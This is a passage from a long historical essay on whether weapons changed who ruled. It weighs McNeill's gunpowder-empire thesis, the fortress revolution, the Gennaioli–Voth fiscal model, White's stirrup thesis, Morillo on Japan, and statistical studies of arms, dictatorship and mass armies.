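The three princes who battered down Sickingen's castle in 1523 continued to rule separate states, and western Europe stayed divided among dozens of rulers. Further east, single dynasties were building much larger states. By the late 1570s the Ottoman sultans ruled from Hungary to Egypt, the tsars of Muscovy held the Volga down to the Caspian Sea, and the Mughal emperors controlled most of northern India.

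McNeill argues that a ruler who monopolised siege cannon could unite a large territory, because nobody could shelter from him behind stone walls any longer. In western Europe no ruler had such a monopoly, and engineers soon learned to build fortresses that withstood cannon. Historians often call the large states "gunpowder empires", usually meaning the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Safavids of Iran. McNeill adds Muscovy and, with reservations, China and Japan.

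### Constantinople and the Ottomans

The land walls of Constantinople, the Byzantine capital, had kept out besiegers for a thousand years. Mehmed II could breach them in 1453 because he had hired Christian foreigners to make his guns. The best known was a Hungarian called Urban, who first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor and left when the emperor could not pay him enough. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, describes the sultan's cannon-makers as German and Hungarian, and notes that master gunsmiths of the time willingly sold their services.

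The guns fired for about seven weeks before Mehmed's troops stormed the city. *Introduction to volume III* of the *Cambridge History of War* (Parrott and Ágoston, 2025) warns against giving the guns all the credit. They made an assault possible, but it succeeded because the sultan had far more men. By Ágoston's figures, 70,000 besiegers faced 10,000 defenders, and the Ottomans had plenty of food, shot and powder. The defenders filled the breaches at night with earth and timber, but they had too few men to keep this up along several kilometres of wall.

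The Ottomans also held much of Anatolia and the Balkans by 1400, before these guns appeared. McNeill himself attributes their control of the provinces to the sultan's household, a standing force of slaves taken mostly from Christian villages in the Balkans. The household included the Janissaries, who were foot soldiers with handguns, and supplied the governors and commanders. Most of the army were landholding horsemen, who reported for service each year partly because they knew the household troops could crush a rebellion.

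Siege guns could help the Ottomans only where they could transport them. Sultan Suleiman I left Constantinople on 10 May 1529 and reached Vienna in late September without his heaviest guns. His men had to be home for the winter, so he abandoned the siege after less than three weeks.

### Iran, India and Muscovy

The Safavid state fits the label "gunpowder empire" worst, and McNeill doubts that it should count as one at all. Shah Isma'il founded it in 1501 with tribal cavalry, many of whom revered him as a holy figure. In 1514 the Ottomans beat him at Chaldiran with Janissaries and light field guns. Only Abbas I, who came to the throne in 1587, built up strong artillery and infantry with handguns, which he used to counterbalance the tribal chiefs. Guns therefore helped a shah gain power within the country, but nearly a century after cavalry had created the state. After the dynasty fell, the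 warlord Nadir Shah reunited much of its territory in the 1730s and 1740s, and Parrott and Ágoston point out that his army too consisted mainly of tribal cavalry.

The Mughals have a better claim to an empire united by cannon. Babur, their founder, invaded from Kabul and defeated the sultan of Delhi in 1526. His craftsmen cast siege guns on the spot when he needed to break a fortress, but he depended on cavalry. Horses bred badly in the Indian climate, so he had to import them from the north. Rivals drove his son out of India for years. Babur's grandson Akbar, who reigned from 1556 to 1605, made the empire last by regularising taxes, reaching agreements with Hindu landowners and assembling a large stock of siege guns.

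McNeill makes the fairly modest claim that siege guns gave the Mughals a longer reach than earlier invaders, many of whom had conquered northern India and lost it within a generation or two. The Mughals could not easily haul guns up to hilltop fortresses, so their hold on hilly country was always weak. They also had no monopoly on guns. According to the historian Kaushik Roy, whose work Parrott and Ágoston summarise, armies in the Deccan, in south-central India, were using muskets and iron cannon in large numbers by the mid-sixteenth century.

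Muscovy comes closest to McNeill's account. Ivan III, who reigned from 1462 to 1505, hired an Italian engineer, Aristotele Fioravanti, who ran his artillery. McNeill argues that Ivan had the only mobile siege guns in the Russian lands and could move them to almost any stronghold, by barge in summer or by sledge in winter. In 1485 he surrounded the rival city of Tver, which surrendered within days.

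But Ivan III had beaten Novgorod, his richest rival, in a field battle in 1471, and he blockaded the city into submission in the winter of 1477–78. His army was mostly light cavalry who fought much like their Tatar enemies. When Ivan IV took Kazan on the Volga in 1552, his men broke in after exploding gunpowder in tunnels under the walls. McNeill's argument does explain where Muscovy grew. It expanded quickly to the south and east, where its opponents had few guns, and lost ground in the west to Sweden and Poland, which had many.

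### Japan's unification and its limits on arms

Japan's unifiers relied on handguns more than on siege cannon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to a southern island in 1543, and local swordsmiths soon copied them. A farmer could learn to use a matchlock quickly, while a samurai trained for years with the bow and sword, so the lords fighting for control of Japan armed farmers in large numbers. At Nagashino in 1575, Oda Nobunaga's gunners shot down an enemy's cavalry. McNeill says there were ten thousand gunners, though many historians favor a figure of three thousand or fewer. Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had united the country by 1590.

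The rulers who had won with this weapon took it away from farmers, although Orwell's rule suggests that it should have given farmers more power. In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered farmers to surrender their swords, spears, bows and guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who governed Japan from 1603, began to restrict gun-making in 1607 and had an effective monopoly on it by 1625. In 1615 they ordered each lord to keep only one castle in his domain.

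Japan had no major war for two centuries after the Tokugawa shoguns crushed a largely Christian rebellion in 1637–38. Villagers kept many guns to protect crops from animals, so McNeill goes too far when he writes that guns rusted and disappeared in this period. But nobody organised those villagers into an army. The monopoly in Japan came after unification, which reverses the order in McNeill's thesis.

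### Did guns hold these empires together?

Cavalry did much of the fighting in most of these states, and rulers kept the provinces obedient through taxes, religious loyalty or a disciplined household. Many of their opponents also had guns. Parrott and Ágoston add that between 1450 and 1850 no single improvement in firearms made older weapons obsolete at once, and that Asian gun-founders could equal European ones. In the essay that sets out the thesis, McNeill concedes that rulers used guns too differently for "gunpowder empire" to describe one common type of state.

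China is the hardest case for the thesis. The Ming dynasty had united the country by the 1380s, decades before anyone made guns that could reliably break city walls. Chinese cities also had packed-earth walls thick enough to resist artillery, yet these walls did not divide China into small states. Walls protect a region's independence only if someone independent of the central government controls them, and in China the emperor's officials usually controlled them.

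A weaker version of the thesis survives these objections. A ruler with the best field army could win battles without guns, but the losers could then retreat into fortresses and wait for him to leave. Siege guns let him take the fortresses and finish the war. This describes the Mughals and Muscovy fairly well.

### Burgundy's gunmakers and the earthen wall at Pisa

Several western European rulers also had strong field armies and good siege guns, and McNeill suggests that one of them could have dominated the region with them. In the 1470s the most skilled gunmakers worked in the Low Countries, which belonged to Charles the Bold, duke of Burgundy. Charles hoped to join his scattered lands into a kingdom between France and Germany. Swiss pikemen and their allies beat him at Grandson and Murten in 1476, capturing hundreds of his guns, and killed him at Nancy in January 1477.

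Louis XI of France seized the duchy of Burgundy itself. Charles's daughter Mary married Maximilian of Habsburg, the future emperor, who kept most of the Low Countries. Two hostile dynasties now each had some of the guns and gunmakers, and neither could get far ahead of the other.

The answer to the new guns came in 1500, when a Florentine army with French help attacked Pisa and breached its stone wall. Behind the breach, the Pisans had dug a ditch and piled the soil into a bank. Cannonballs that would have smashed masonry sank into the soft earth, and soldiers who came through the gap had to cross the ditch under fire. The attack failed. (Florence took Pisa in 1509 by starving it.)

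Italian engineers developed this emergency measure into the trace italienne. They built low, thick walls backed with earth and set them behind a wide ditch, so the besiegers' guns had little to hit. A low wall is easier to climb, so defenders needed to be able to shoot along its whole length. Round towers always left a patch of ground at their foot that no defender could see. The engineers replaced them with bastions, angled platforms that jutted out from the wall, and placed each one so its guns covered the sides of its neighbours and the ditch between them. An attacker now had to dig trenches forward for weeks, silence the bastions' guns and fill in the ditch, or starve the defenders out. Builders understood the main principles by about 1520.

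McNeill argues that the new fortresses came just in time to stop Charles V, who by 1519 had inherited Spain, Naples and the Low Countries and become Holy Roman Emperor. Charles's army captured the king of France at Pavia in 1525, but Charles did not conquer France. The new fortresses can't have been the main reason, because France still had few of them at the time. Charles was short of money, and in 1527 his unpaid troops sacked Rome.

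Charles's siege of Metz in 1552 is better evidence. The French commander, the duke of Guise, had his men pile up earth behind the old walls. Charles's guns brought down a long stretch of wall, but his soldiers saw the rampart behind it and did not attack. He gave up around the new year, after cold and disease had killed thousands of his men.

### The price of safety

The new fortresses were very expensive. Louis XIV of France reportedly asked whether the walls of Besançon were made of gold. According to McNeill, the fortresses also needed even more big guns than the besiegers did. The Italian republic of Siena began building a ring of new fortifications in 1553, which left it too little money for an army, and it surrendered in 1555 after a long siege. Many towns saved money by strengthening their medieval walls with earth, as the Pisans had done.

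The new fortresses therefore helped keep power divided among countries, because even the strongest state could no longer overrun its neighbours in a season. Within a country they often concentrated power, because a king could afford a line of them along his border while a knight like Sickingen could not afford one.

### Could one ruler have dominated western Europe?

McNeill speculates that a ruler who kept the Burgundian lands together and monopolised the new guns for a generation might have dominated western Europe wherever he could take them. French and Burgundian gunmakers had perfected mobile siege guns by 1477, and the Pisans built their earthen wall in 1500, so the opportunity lasted for about the generation that McNeill's ruler would have needed.

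A Burgundian monopoly on cannon is less plausible. Peifer describes Flemish, German and Italian craftsmen selling both guns and skills throughout Christendom, with the free cities of Germany and Italy among the first buyers. Bell-founders, who could also cast bronze guns, worked all over Europe. Even if a duke of Burgundy had forbidden his own gunmakers to leave, a bell-founder in Nuremberg could still have copied a captured gun. The duke's control of the Low Countries was also insecure, since their cities often rebelled.

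A monopoly on siege guns also would not have won the battles that had to come first. Charles the Bold had some of the best artillery in Europe but lost to pikemen three times in ten months. If he had been more successful, his opportunity for conquest would probably have ended sooner. The Pisans built their wall only six years after Charles VIII brought his guns to Italy, and they needed little more than spades. A conqueror who threatened everyone would have given many more people a reason to build such walls and to form alliances like the one that drove the French from Naples. If Burgundy had survived, it would more likely have become another great power than the ruler of western Europe.

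### How money came to decide wars

When no ruler could win a war quickly, the advantage went to the one who could keep paying for it. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2012) uses this idea to explain how Europe went from more than 500 states and statelets in 1500 to domination by a few strong states in 1800.

In their model, two rulers may go to war with each other. At the start, local lords and towns collect the taxes and keep them. A ruler can take over tax collection district by district, but he has to buy off or crush whoever runs each one. He begins with the easiest districts, so every further one costs more, and the cost climbs fastest in a divided country. If war comes, both rulers spend their current revenue on it, and the winner takes the future revenue of both countries. In one version, with equal populations, the first ruler's chance of victory is:

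chance of winning = *R*₁^*λ* / (*R*₁^*λ* + *R*₂^*λ*)

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two rulers' revenues, and *λ* measures the importance of money in war. Suppose the first ruler has twice the second's revenue. His chance of winning is 50% if *λ* is 0, 67% if *λ* is 1 and 89% if *λ* is 3. Gennaioli and Voth treat cannon, fortresses, standing armies and permanent navies as raising *λ*.

The model implies that the danger of war can make states weaker. For two identical countries, the revenue that each ruler chooses to build up is:

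revenue = peacetime revenue × [1 + *θ*(*λ* − 3) / 4]

Here *θ* is the probability of war, and "peacetime revenue" is what the ruler would build up if war were impossible. With *θ* at 50% and *λ* at 1, each ruler builds up only 75% of that level, because he might well lose whatever he built. With *λ* at 5, each builds up 125%. When one country is more divided than the other, a moderate rise in *λ* leads the ruler of the cohesive country to invest because he expects to win, while his rival finds competing too expensive and drops out. If *λ* rises far enough, the ruler of the divided country has to invest too.

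To see whether money really did come to matter more, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 battles fought in Europe between 1500 and 1800, 80 of them at sea. Their counts by period cover 370 of these:

| Period | Battles | Victories for the side with more revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1650 | 57 | 25% |
| 1650–1700 | 60 | 57% |
| 1700–1750 | 69 | 51% |
| 1750–1775 | 50 | 62% |
| 1775–1800 | 134 | 63% |

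Gennaioli and Voth found that the richer side was about 30 percentage points more likely to win after 1650 than before, after allowing for population and the size of the revenue gap. But the odds were back to even in 1700–1750. More than a third of the battles also come from the last 25 years of their data, when revolutionary France was conscripting huge armies, so its tax revenue does not fully measure their strength.

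The earliest figure is also strange. If money hardly mattered before 1650, the richer side should have won about half its battles, but it won only a quarter. Either something else favoured the poorer side or 57 battles are too few to judge by. A more serious problem for the theory is that the researchers found no clear evidence that a given gap in revenue counted for more after 1650 than before, which is what a higher *λ* means. They also left out sieges, which the new fortresses had made expensive.

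The date of the change suggests that fortresses were only part of the cause, since builders had understood the trace italienne for 130 years by 1650. Armies had grown much larger over that time, and governments were beginning to keep both armies and large navies in peacetime. Excluding Russia and the Ottomans, European states had about 300,000 soldiers in 1550 and over a million in 1780.

### Cohesive states and divided ones

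Gennaioli and Voth measured how divided a country was by counting the states that had existed in 1300 within its borders of 1500. Before 1650, this number had little connection with how much tax a government raised. After 1650, each additional state was associated with about 2.8 grams less silver in tax per person a year. Over the whole period, a country one standard deviation more divided raised 18 grams less, a difference equal to half the average. This result comes from only 67 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth present it as a correlation that fits their model, not as proof of a cause.

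Between 1550 and 1700, Spain's forces shrank from 163,000 soldiers and sailors to 63,000, while England's grew from 66,000 to 191,000. The Spanish king taxed Castile heavily but got little from his other kingdoms, each of which had its own laws and privileges. When his minister Olivares tried to make them contribute more in the seventeenth century, Catalonia, Portugal and Naples rebelled, and Portugal broke away for good. England was already less divided, and after the revolution of 1688 Parliament gave the crown far more money in return for more control over it. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only a twentieth of it in 1780, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

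However, strong states could form before gunpowder made war expensive. Qin's household registers and weapons workshops are good evidence that constant war produced a highly capable state in China's Warring States period, although Gennaioli and Voth claim that it produced none.

The Dutch fit the model poorly in another way. Their republic was a federation of seven provinces, each of which controlled its own taxes, yet it raised enough money to hold off Spain. Representative assemblies probably help to explain this, as they do in England, because the merchants who paid for the war also helped to run it. According to Peifer, a small state needed money for professional troops, modern fortresses, or favourable geography and allies to survive against a great monarchy. The Dutch had all of these, and Spain recognised their independence in 1648, after eighty years of intermittent war.

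## Do weapons change who rules, or do rulers choose the weapons?

The Dutch needed money before they could have fortresses and professional troops. Charles VII had his taxes before he recovered Normandy, and Alalakh had its nobles before any of them became maryannu. In all these cases power came first and the weapon added to it, which counts against the view that weapons decide who rules.

When a new weapon and a new kind of government appear together, the weapon may have produced the government, or the government may just as well have paid for the weapon and trained people to use it. Something else, such as growing trade or constant war, may also have produced both. Mangini and Petroff faced this problem with their map of fortified cities, because some rulers may have built the walls only after conquering the land.

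### Lists of victories

Most arguments about weapons start from famous successes, which makes the weapons look more powerful than they were. DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, sets out the usual case for the English longbow before disputing it. Edward I took more than 10,000 archers to Scotland in 1298, three for every mounted man-at-arms, and won. English archers later fought in at least eight more victories, including Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt.

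A list of the longbow's victories leaves out the battles the English lost with it, such as Bannockburn in 1314 and Formigny in 1450. At Patay in 1429, French horsemen rode down the English archers, who had not finished preparing their position.

DeVries argues that arrows rarely killed enough armoured men to win a battle. Instead, they wounded horses, made the attackers bunch together and provoked them into charging in disorder, and English men-at-arms on foot then beat them at close quarters. On this view, a premodern weapon could be effective without being decisive. Rogers replied in 1998 that chroniclers describe arrows killing and wounding men in large numbers. But even if Rogers is right, archers needed time to prepare and other soldiers to protect them, as Patay showed.

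Historians can also credit the wrong technology, or too many technologies, because once people know who won a battle, they can usually find some equipment to explain it. The longbow usually gets the credit for Agincourt, but three scientists who studied how armour exhausts its wearer attributed much of the French defeat to exhaustion. DeVries (2015), in *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt*, objected that both explanations attribute the outcome to a piece of equipment.

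The chariot, the crossbow and siege cannon are a biased sample, since they became famous partly because power seemed to change hands when they arrived. Studying only such cases can make a weapon seem to change who rules even when it doesn't. Suppose 40 societies adopt an expensive weapon, and a new elite takes power within a century in 10 of them. Suppose another 120 never adopt it, and a new elite takes power in 30 of those. The rate is 25% in both groups, so the weapon made no difference. A historian who studied only the ten societies with both the weapon and a new elite would still have ten persuasive stories about the weapon bringing that elite to power.

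### The stirrup and the knights

The best-known warning against such stories concerns the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped create feudalism. A rider without stirrups has to strike with the strength of his arm and can easily fall off. With stirrups and a high-backed saddle, he can clamp a lance under his arm and hit with the weight of the moving horse.

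White thought that stirrups reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century, and that their leader, Charles Martel, saw what they made possible. Martel seized land from the Church and granted it to men who would serve him as heavy cavalry, because only a landowner could afford the horses and armour. These men and their descendants became the knights. The argument resembles Andreski's account of Persia and Poland.

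Historians have raised serious objections to almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked his evidence in 1963, and Bernard Bachrach did so at greater length in 1970. Archaeologists have found stirrups in only a small share of eighth-century warriors' graves. Frankish campaigns involved many sieges, in which cavalry charges are useless. Martel also had ordinary political reasons to reward his supporters with land. Holding the lance under the arm became standard only around 1100. In the Bayeux Tapestry, made after the Norman conquest of England in 1066, many of the Norman horsemen have stirrups but still throw their spears or stab overarm.

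Other societies had stirrups without the same result. Chinese riders used them by the fourth century AD and Byzantine cavalry by about 600, and neither society broke up into knights' estates. White knew this was a difficulty. He noted that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and kept fighting on foot, and he wrote that a new device only opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. But then the explanation for why the Franks responded to the stirrup as they did has to come from Frankish society.

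Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, adds the logical objection that if the stirrup made cavalry dominant, another invention has to explain why infantry later beat it, since the horsemen still had their stirrups. Gunpowder is the obvious candidate, but the Swiss were already beating horsemen with pikes, a weapon that dates from the time of Alexander the Great.

The thesis survived for so long partly because military historians are used to technological determinism, the belief that a technology determines what follows from it. Walton (2019), in *Technological Determinism(s) and the Study of War*, warns that they can slip into this belief without stating it. He finds the same habit among soldiers and political leaders, who often expect new technology to transform war.

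### Did strong government come before guns?

Morillo's own explanation is that strong infantry generally requires a strong government to assemble the men and feed them while they train. Horses will not gallop into a solid line of men, so a cavalry charge works by frightening some of the men into running and then riding through the gaps. The infantry can hold if each man trusts the men beside him to stay. Men from the same town may already have this trust, but strangers have to build it by drilling and fighting together. To attack, infantry must also learn to march without losing formation.

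By contrast, a landowning family can raise its sons to fight on horseback, and they can practise with a few friends. Cavalry can therefore flourish where central government is weak, and the families who supply it have an interest in keeping that government weak.

This reverses the usual account of early modern Europe, which Morillo takes from the historian Geoffrey Parker. In Parker's account, muskets defeated cavalry and cannon defeated castles. New fortresses then made sieges long again, long sieges required larger armies, and governments had to become more efficient to pay for them. Morillo objects that Edward I's castles in Wales were as hard to besiege as many sixteenth-century fortresses, yet armies did not grow comparably in response. He also cites John Lynn's finding that European armies grew in three stages separated by long pauses, which fits changes in policy and administration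 better than a steady response to new fortresses.

In Europe, guns and governments developed together over centuries, so it is hard to say which came first. Japan offers a cleaner test because developed guns arrived there in a known year, 1543. If guns led to large infantry armies and stronger governments, both should appear after 1543, and probably decades after, because guns played no significant part in Japanese battles until the early 1560s. If stronger government came first, much of the change should be visible before 1543.

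The Onin War, which ended in 1477, destroyed what was left of central authority in Japan. Local lords, or daimyo, then built small, compact states and fought one another for survival. By 1491 one of them, Hojo Soun, was administering conquered land himself and funding his army with the income. Other daimyo wrote law codes, moved their warriors off their estates into towns around the lord's castle, and paid them in rice. Villagers who wanted protection from local warriors turned to the daimyo, who recruited the better-armed villagers as foot soldiers.

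The house rules of the Asakura family, compiled around 1481, contain a calculation much like those in Andreski's theory: a sword worth 10,000 cash will not defeat a hundred men with spears worth 100 cash each, so a lord should buy the spears. Armies before 1477 had often numbered in the hundreds and rarely in the thousands. By the 1540s and 1550s, when guns were still rare, a single domain could field a few tens of thousands of men, mostly on foot. When guns spread, the daimyo bought them and gave them to soldiers who were already used to obeying orders.

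The order of events is good evidence that guns did not start the change in Japan, but it does not show that they had little effect later. Morillo accepts that they reinforced trends already under way. He also says that figures for armies just after 1477 are scarce, so the growth before 1543 is easier to see in outline than to measure.

Morillo's general rule about strong government is less secure. The Swiss, whom he considers the first infantry able to attack cavalry in formation, came from self-governing valleys and towns with hardly any central government. They trusted one another because they lived together. Infantry needs organisation, which either a king or a town council can supply. Morillo also argues that the daimyo in Japan governed better because they were in constant danger of conquest by their neighbours, so war matters a great deal in his account even though no particular weapon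 does.

### What predicts a society's weapons?

If strong governments generally produced better weapons, large and well-run states should have pulled ahead of the rest in weaponry. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) tested this over almost 10,000 years, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. The study took 35 small regions around the world, each about 100 km across, and recorded which society held each one at the start of every century. This produced a sample of 373 societies, from autonomous villages to empires. Choosing regions in advance, instead of picking famous weapons, avoids much of the bias in the longbow list.

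For each society they answered 46 yes-or-no questions about military technology. These covered metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. A weapon counted only if the society used it on a significant scale. They combined the answers into a single score and asked which conditions predicted the score a century later. In simplified form, their model is:

score now = *a* + *b* × score a century ago + *c* × (score a century ago)² + *g* × other conditions a century ago + error

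Because the other conditions come a century earlier, later weapons cannot have caused them. The coefficient *g* measures how much they add to what the region's own past score predicts. These conditions helped:

| Condition a century earlier | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Use of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Related language to well-armed societies | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
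| Farm yields | 0.020 |

A coefficient of 0.047 means that a region one standard deviation higher in iron and cavalry had a score 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later. These effects look tiny because a region's existing weapons predicted most of its later score, but they could add up over many centuries. The full model accounted for 96% of the variation in scores, and for 72% without the terms for past scores and related societies.

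Neither a society's size nor its sophistication detectably predicted improvement in its weapons over the following century, once the researchers took the other conditions into account. They measured size by population, territory, largest settlement and levels of hierarchy, and sophistication by governance, infrastructure, information systems and money. At any given time, though, large, sophisticated states tended to have more advanced weapons than small ones.

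Arabian societies, for example, were fairly small in the early first millennium AD, but around AD 300 they adopted much of the equipment used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade linked them more closely to Rome and Persia. Arabia did not become the seat of an empire until about three centuries later.

Turchin and colleagues treat their causal conclusions as provisional, and some of the predictors are hard to interpret. World population is the same for every region in a given century and mostly rises, so it cannot explain why one region was ahead of another. Anything else that grew over time might have predicted the scores just as well. Being close to the Silk Routes could have brought wealth and administrative ideas along with weapons, and so strengthened both states and armies.

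This result need not contradict Morillo, because the two studies measure different things. A Japanese domain with a few hundred spearmen in 1450 and ten thousand in 1550 would be recorded the same way for spears in both years. Data taken at hundred-year intervals would also miss most of a change that took sixty years. The findings are compatible if rulers had little control over which weapons reached their part of the world but a good deal of control over how many people they armed and who commanded them. For example, a ruler whose neighbours had adopted cavalry could not safely go without a way to counter it.

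The study is about where weapons came from, so it cannot show whether they changed who ruled. The best statistical evidence on that question comes from a much more recent period.

### Dictators and imported weapons

*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) tracks the adoption of 29 military technologies useful for repression in all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. According to Scientia, the list includes the breech-loading rifle, the machine gun and the combat helicopter. The rifle, which Orwell thought helped rebels, can help a dictator just as well if his soldiers have it and his opponents don't.

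Hariri and Wingender found that, among autocracies with similar income per person, those with more advanced arms than the median were half as likely to become democratic as the others. If each less well-armed autocracy had a 2% chance of democratising each year and each better-armed one had a 1% chance, about 40% of the first group and 22% of the second would have become democracies after 25 years. They also found that popular resistance made democratisation more likely only where arms technology was not ahead of economic development.

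This comparison alone can't show that the weapons protected the dictators. Rulers who expect a revolution may buy more machine guns. In that case the well-armed regimes were in more danger to begin with, and the comparison understates how much the weapons protected them. Or rulers who are already secure may have money to spare for helicopters, in which case the comparison overstates the protection.

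To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many weapons a country has but has no other connection with whether it becomes democratic. Theirs was the adoption of weapons in other countries, with nearby countries counting for more because weapons tend to spread from neighbour to neighbour. In simplified form:

predicted weapons = Σ (weapons in country *j* / distance to *j*) / Σ (1 / distance to *j*)

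Suppose a country has only two others to learn from. One is 1,000 km away and has 20 of the technologies, and the other is 4,000 km away and has 10. The nearer one counts four times as much, so the country's predicted number of technologies is (4 × 20 + 10) / 5, or 18. If countries with high predicted numbers stay autocratic for longer, their dictators' fears cannot be the reason, because dictators do not choose their neighbours' weapons. Using this method, Hariri and Wingender concluded that the spread of repressive weapons had held back democracy around the world.

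The method fails if the neighbours' weapons matter in some other way. For instance, well-armed neighbours might make war more likely, and a war might give the government an excuse to cancel elections. Hariri and Wingender checked for this and reported that their instrument was unrelated to income, trade, wars and lesser military disputes.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same main results. They then gave older technologies less weight, reasoning that a rifle from 1900 is of little use in 2000. The estimates hardly changed in size, though some became less statistically certain. Leaving out one country, decade or world region at a time also made little difference.

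The check on the instrument held up less well. Sen and colleagues shuffled its values at random 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version was as strongly related to each outcome as the real one. This never happened for trade or military disputes, but it happened once for income and 21 times for wars between states. These results suggest that the instrument is related to all four outcomes, which Hariri and Wingender had hoped to rule out.

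Sen and colleagues say only that this part of the evidence is somewhat less clear. They shuffled the instrument's finished values because rebuilding it for every shuffle would have taken about ten days of computing. Neighbouring countries and successive years resemble each other, and shuffling destroys that resemblance, which can make a relationship look more certain than it is. Still, the doubt is more serious than the successful replication might suggest. Dropping one country at a time shows that the estimate is stable, but a flawed instrument can give a stable estimate too.

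The same weapon can also have different political effects depending on when it arrives. In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, Hariri and Wingender explain that countries outside western Europe have generally adopted new arms much faster than other new technology since at least 1850. Their rulers got modern weapons when few of their subjects could yet demand political rights. In western Europe, arms and industry developed together, so rulers and subjects gained strength at about the same time.

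In this research, weapons mostly help existing rulers stay in power. This is a narrower claim than White's, which was that the stirrup created a new ruling class.

### Why did votes come so long after guns?

Cheap infantry weapons should instead give ordinary people more power, but the vote came centuries later. Swiss foot soldiers beat an army with cavalry at Laupen in 1339, and infantry with handguns helped destroy the French heavy cavalry at Pavia in 1525. France first gave all men a lasting right to vote in 1848, and Britain did so in 1918. In between, many kings who depended on muskets ruled with less consent than before. The French Estates-General, the assembly that represented the clergy, nobles and commoners, did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

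Hariri and Wingender write that representative institutions gained ground in western Europe just as cheap small arms replaced cavalry. That timing is hard to accept for voting rights, which spread about three centuries later.

Part of the answer may be that musket armies were still small compared with the population, so a king could fill them with volunteers, foreigners and the poor. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that armies of millions became possible only with railways. Before then, soldiers had to take most of their food from the land around them, and a large army that stayed in one place soon starved.

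A million men who each eat a kilogram of bread a day need 1,000 tonnes daily. If a horse-drawn wagon carries one tonne and the depot is five days away, each round trip takes ten days, so the army needs 10,000 wagons constantly on the road, plus feed for the horses. A few trains a day could carry the same load. The telegraph, which spread at about the same time as the railways, let commanders control forces of this size.

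To test the argument, Onorato and colleagues gathered figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They compared army sizes before and after three dates. The French Revolution began in 1789, a state first used railways in a major way in war in 1859, when France fought Austria in Italy, and 1970 roughly marks the arrival of accurate cruise missiles. Their basic model is:

army size = country + *a* × after 1789 + *b* × after 1859 + *c* × after 1970 + error

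The country term again removes lasting differences between countries. Armies grew sharply after 1859 and shrank after 1970, in absolute size and as a share of the population. They did not clearly grow after 1789, although many scholars believe that the French Revolution created the mass army by inventing the "nation in arms". Onorato and colleagues think that even France's increase under Napoleon was smaller than people usually suppose.

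They then replaced the dates with more direct measures of the supposed causes, the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles. Countries with more railways mobilised more men, and those with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Once the model included these measures, the dates 1859 and 1970 no longer added much.

Governments might have built railways because they already wanted large armies, rather than raising large armies because they had railways. Against this, Onorato and colleagues cite research by Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalise railways and influence their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. They acknowledge that they have no such answer for cruise missiles, which a state might well buy because it had already decided on a small professional army.

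Conscription fits this pattern less neatly. Onorato and colleagues suggest that railways made it worthwhile to conscript from the whole population, and that conscription then filled the mass armies. But France introduced the draft in 1793 and formalized it in 1798, decades before it had railways. *Drafting the Great Army* describes how Napoleon then conscripted tens of thousands of civilians a year, and how draft dodging hindered him. Qin had conscripted farmers two thousand years earlier. Railways allowed governments to supply far more conscripts, but officials first had to use registers to find them.

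Attitudes mattered too. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, because schools taught children loyalty to the nation. Literacy alone was not associated with larger armies, but railways had a stronger effect on army size where more people could read. Trains could carry a million men to the front, but they were presumably more useful when the men were willing to go.

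All this explains why ordinary men had so little bargaining power in 1550 and more in 1900. It doesn't show that they used that power to win the vote, because the study measures armies, not elections. The German states that fought France in 1870 had conscripts and railways, and all men could vote for a new national parliament. But Britain widened the vote in 1867 and 1884 with an army of volunteers, and most white men in the United States could vote by the 1830s, when its army was tiny. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906.

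The effects of mass war on taxes and incomes are better documented. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to steeper taxes on the rich and a large fall in the richest people's share of income. Governments that had conscripted the poor apparently found it harder to refuse to tax the rich.

### How strong a claim survives?

In *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020), Roland, a historian of military technology, comments on a debate between DeVries and David Zimmerman. He concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic and recommends that historians speak instead of the factors that shape a war. A weapon can change how likely an outcome is without determining it, so it makes sense to ask what would probably have happened without the weapon.

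The claim that weapons changed who ruled is weak for the chariot and the crossbow. Niqmepa of Alalakh would still have had nobles without chariots, though he would have needed another way to mark them out and bind them to his service. If Qin had lacked crossbows, its officials would have registered the same households, and its conscripts would have carried spears and halberds.

The case that weapons change who rules is stronger for siege cannon. Without them, Charles VII could hardly have taken so many strongholds in a single year, and some of their defenders might have held out long enough to bargain. Even so, the guns helped him because he already had a government that could use them. Gennaioli and Voth similarly conclude that expensive wars strengthened states that were already cohesive and often ruined divided ones.

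The evidence on modern dictators covers more countries than any of these cases and supports a moderately strong claim, though there are doubts about the instrument. Weapons seem to do most for people who already have money and an organisation, because they then need help from fewer people or have to fear resistance from fewer. There is much less evidence that a cheap weapon will free people who have neither.

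## What decides how long a military advantage lasts?

Charles VIII of France used much the same siege guns in Brittany in 1488 and in Italy in 1495. He lost Naples within two years, but Brittany is still part of France. The guns can't explain the difference, so how long a winner keeps his gains must depend on something else.

A military advantage can end when rivals copy the weapon, which stays as powerful as before, or when someone finds a counter that makes it less useful to everyone who has it. Either way, the political change the weapon caused may last. By the time the weapon is common or obsolete, the people who gained from it may own the land, collect the taxes and command the army, so they no longer need it to stay in power.

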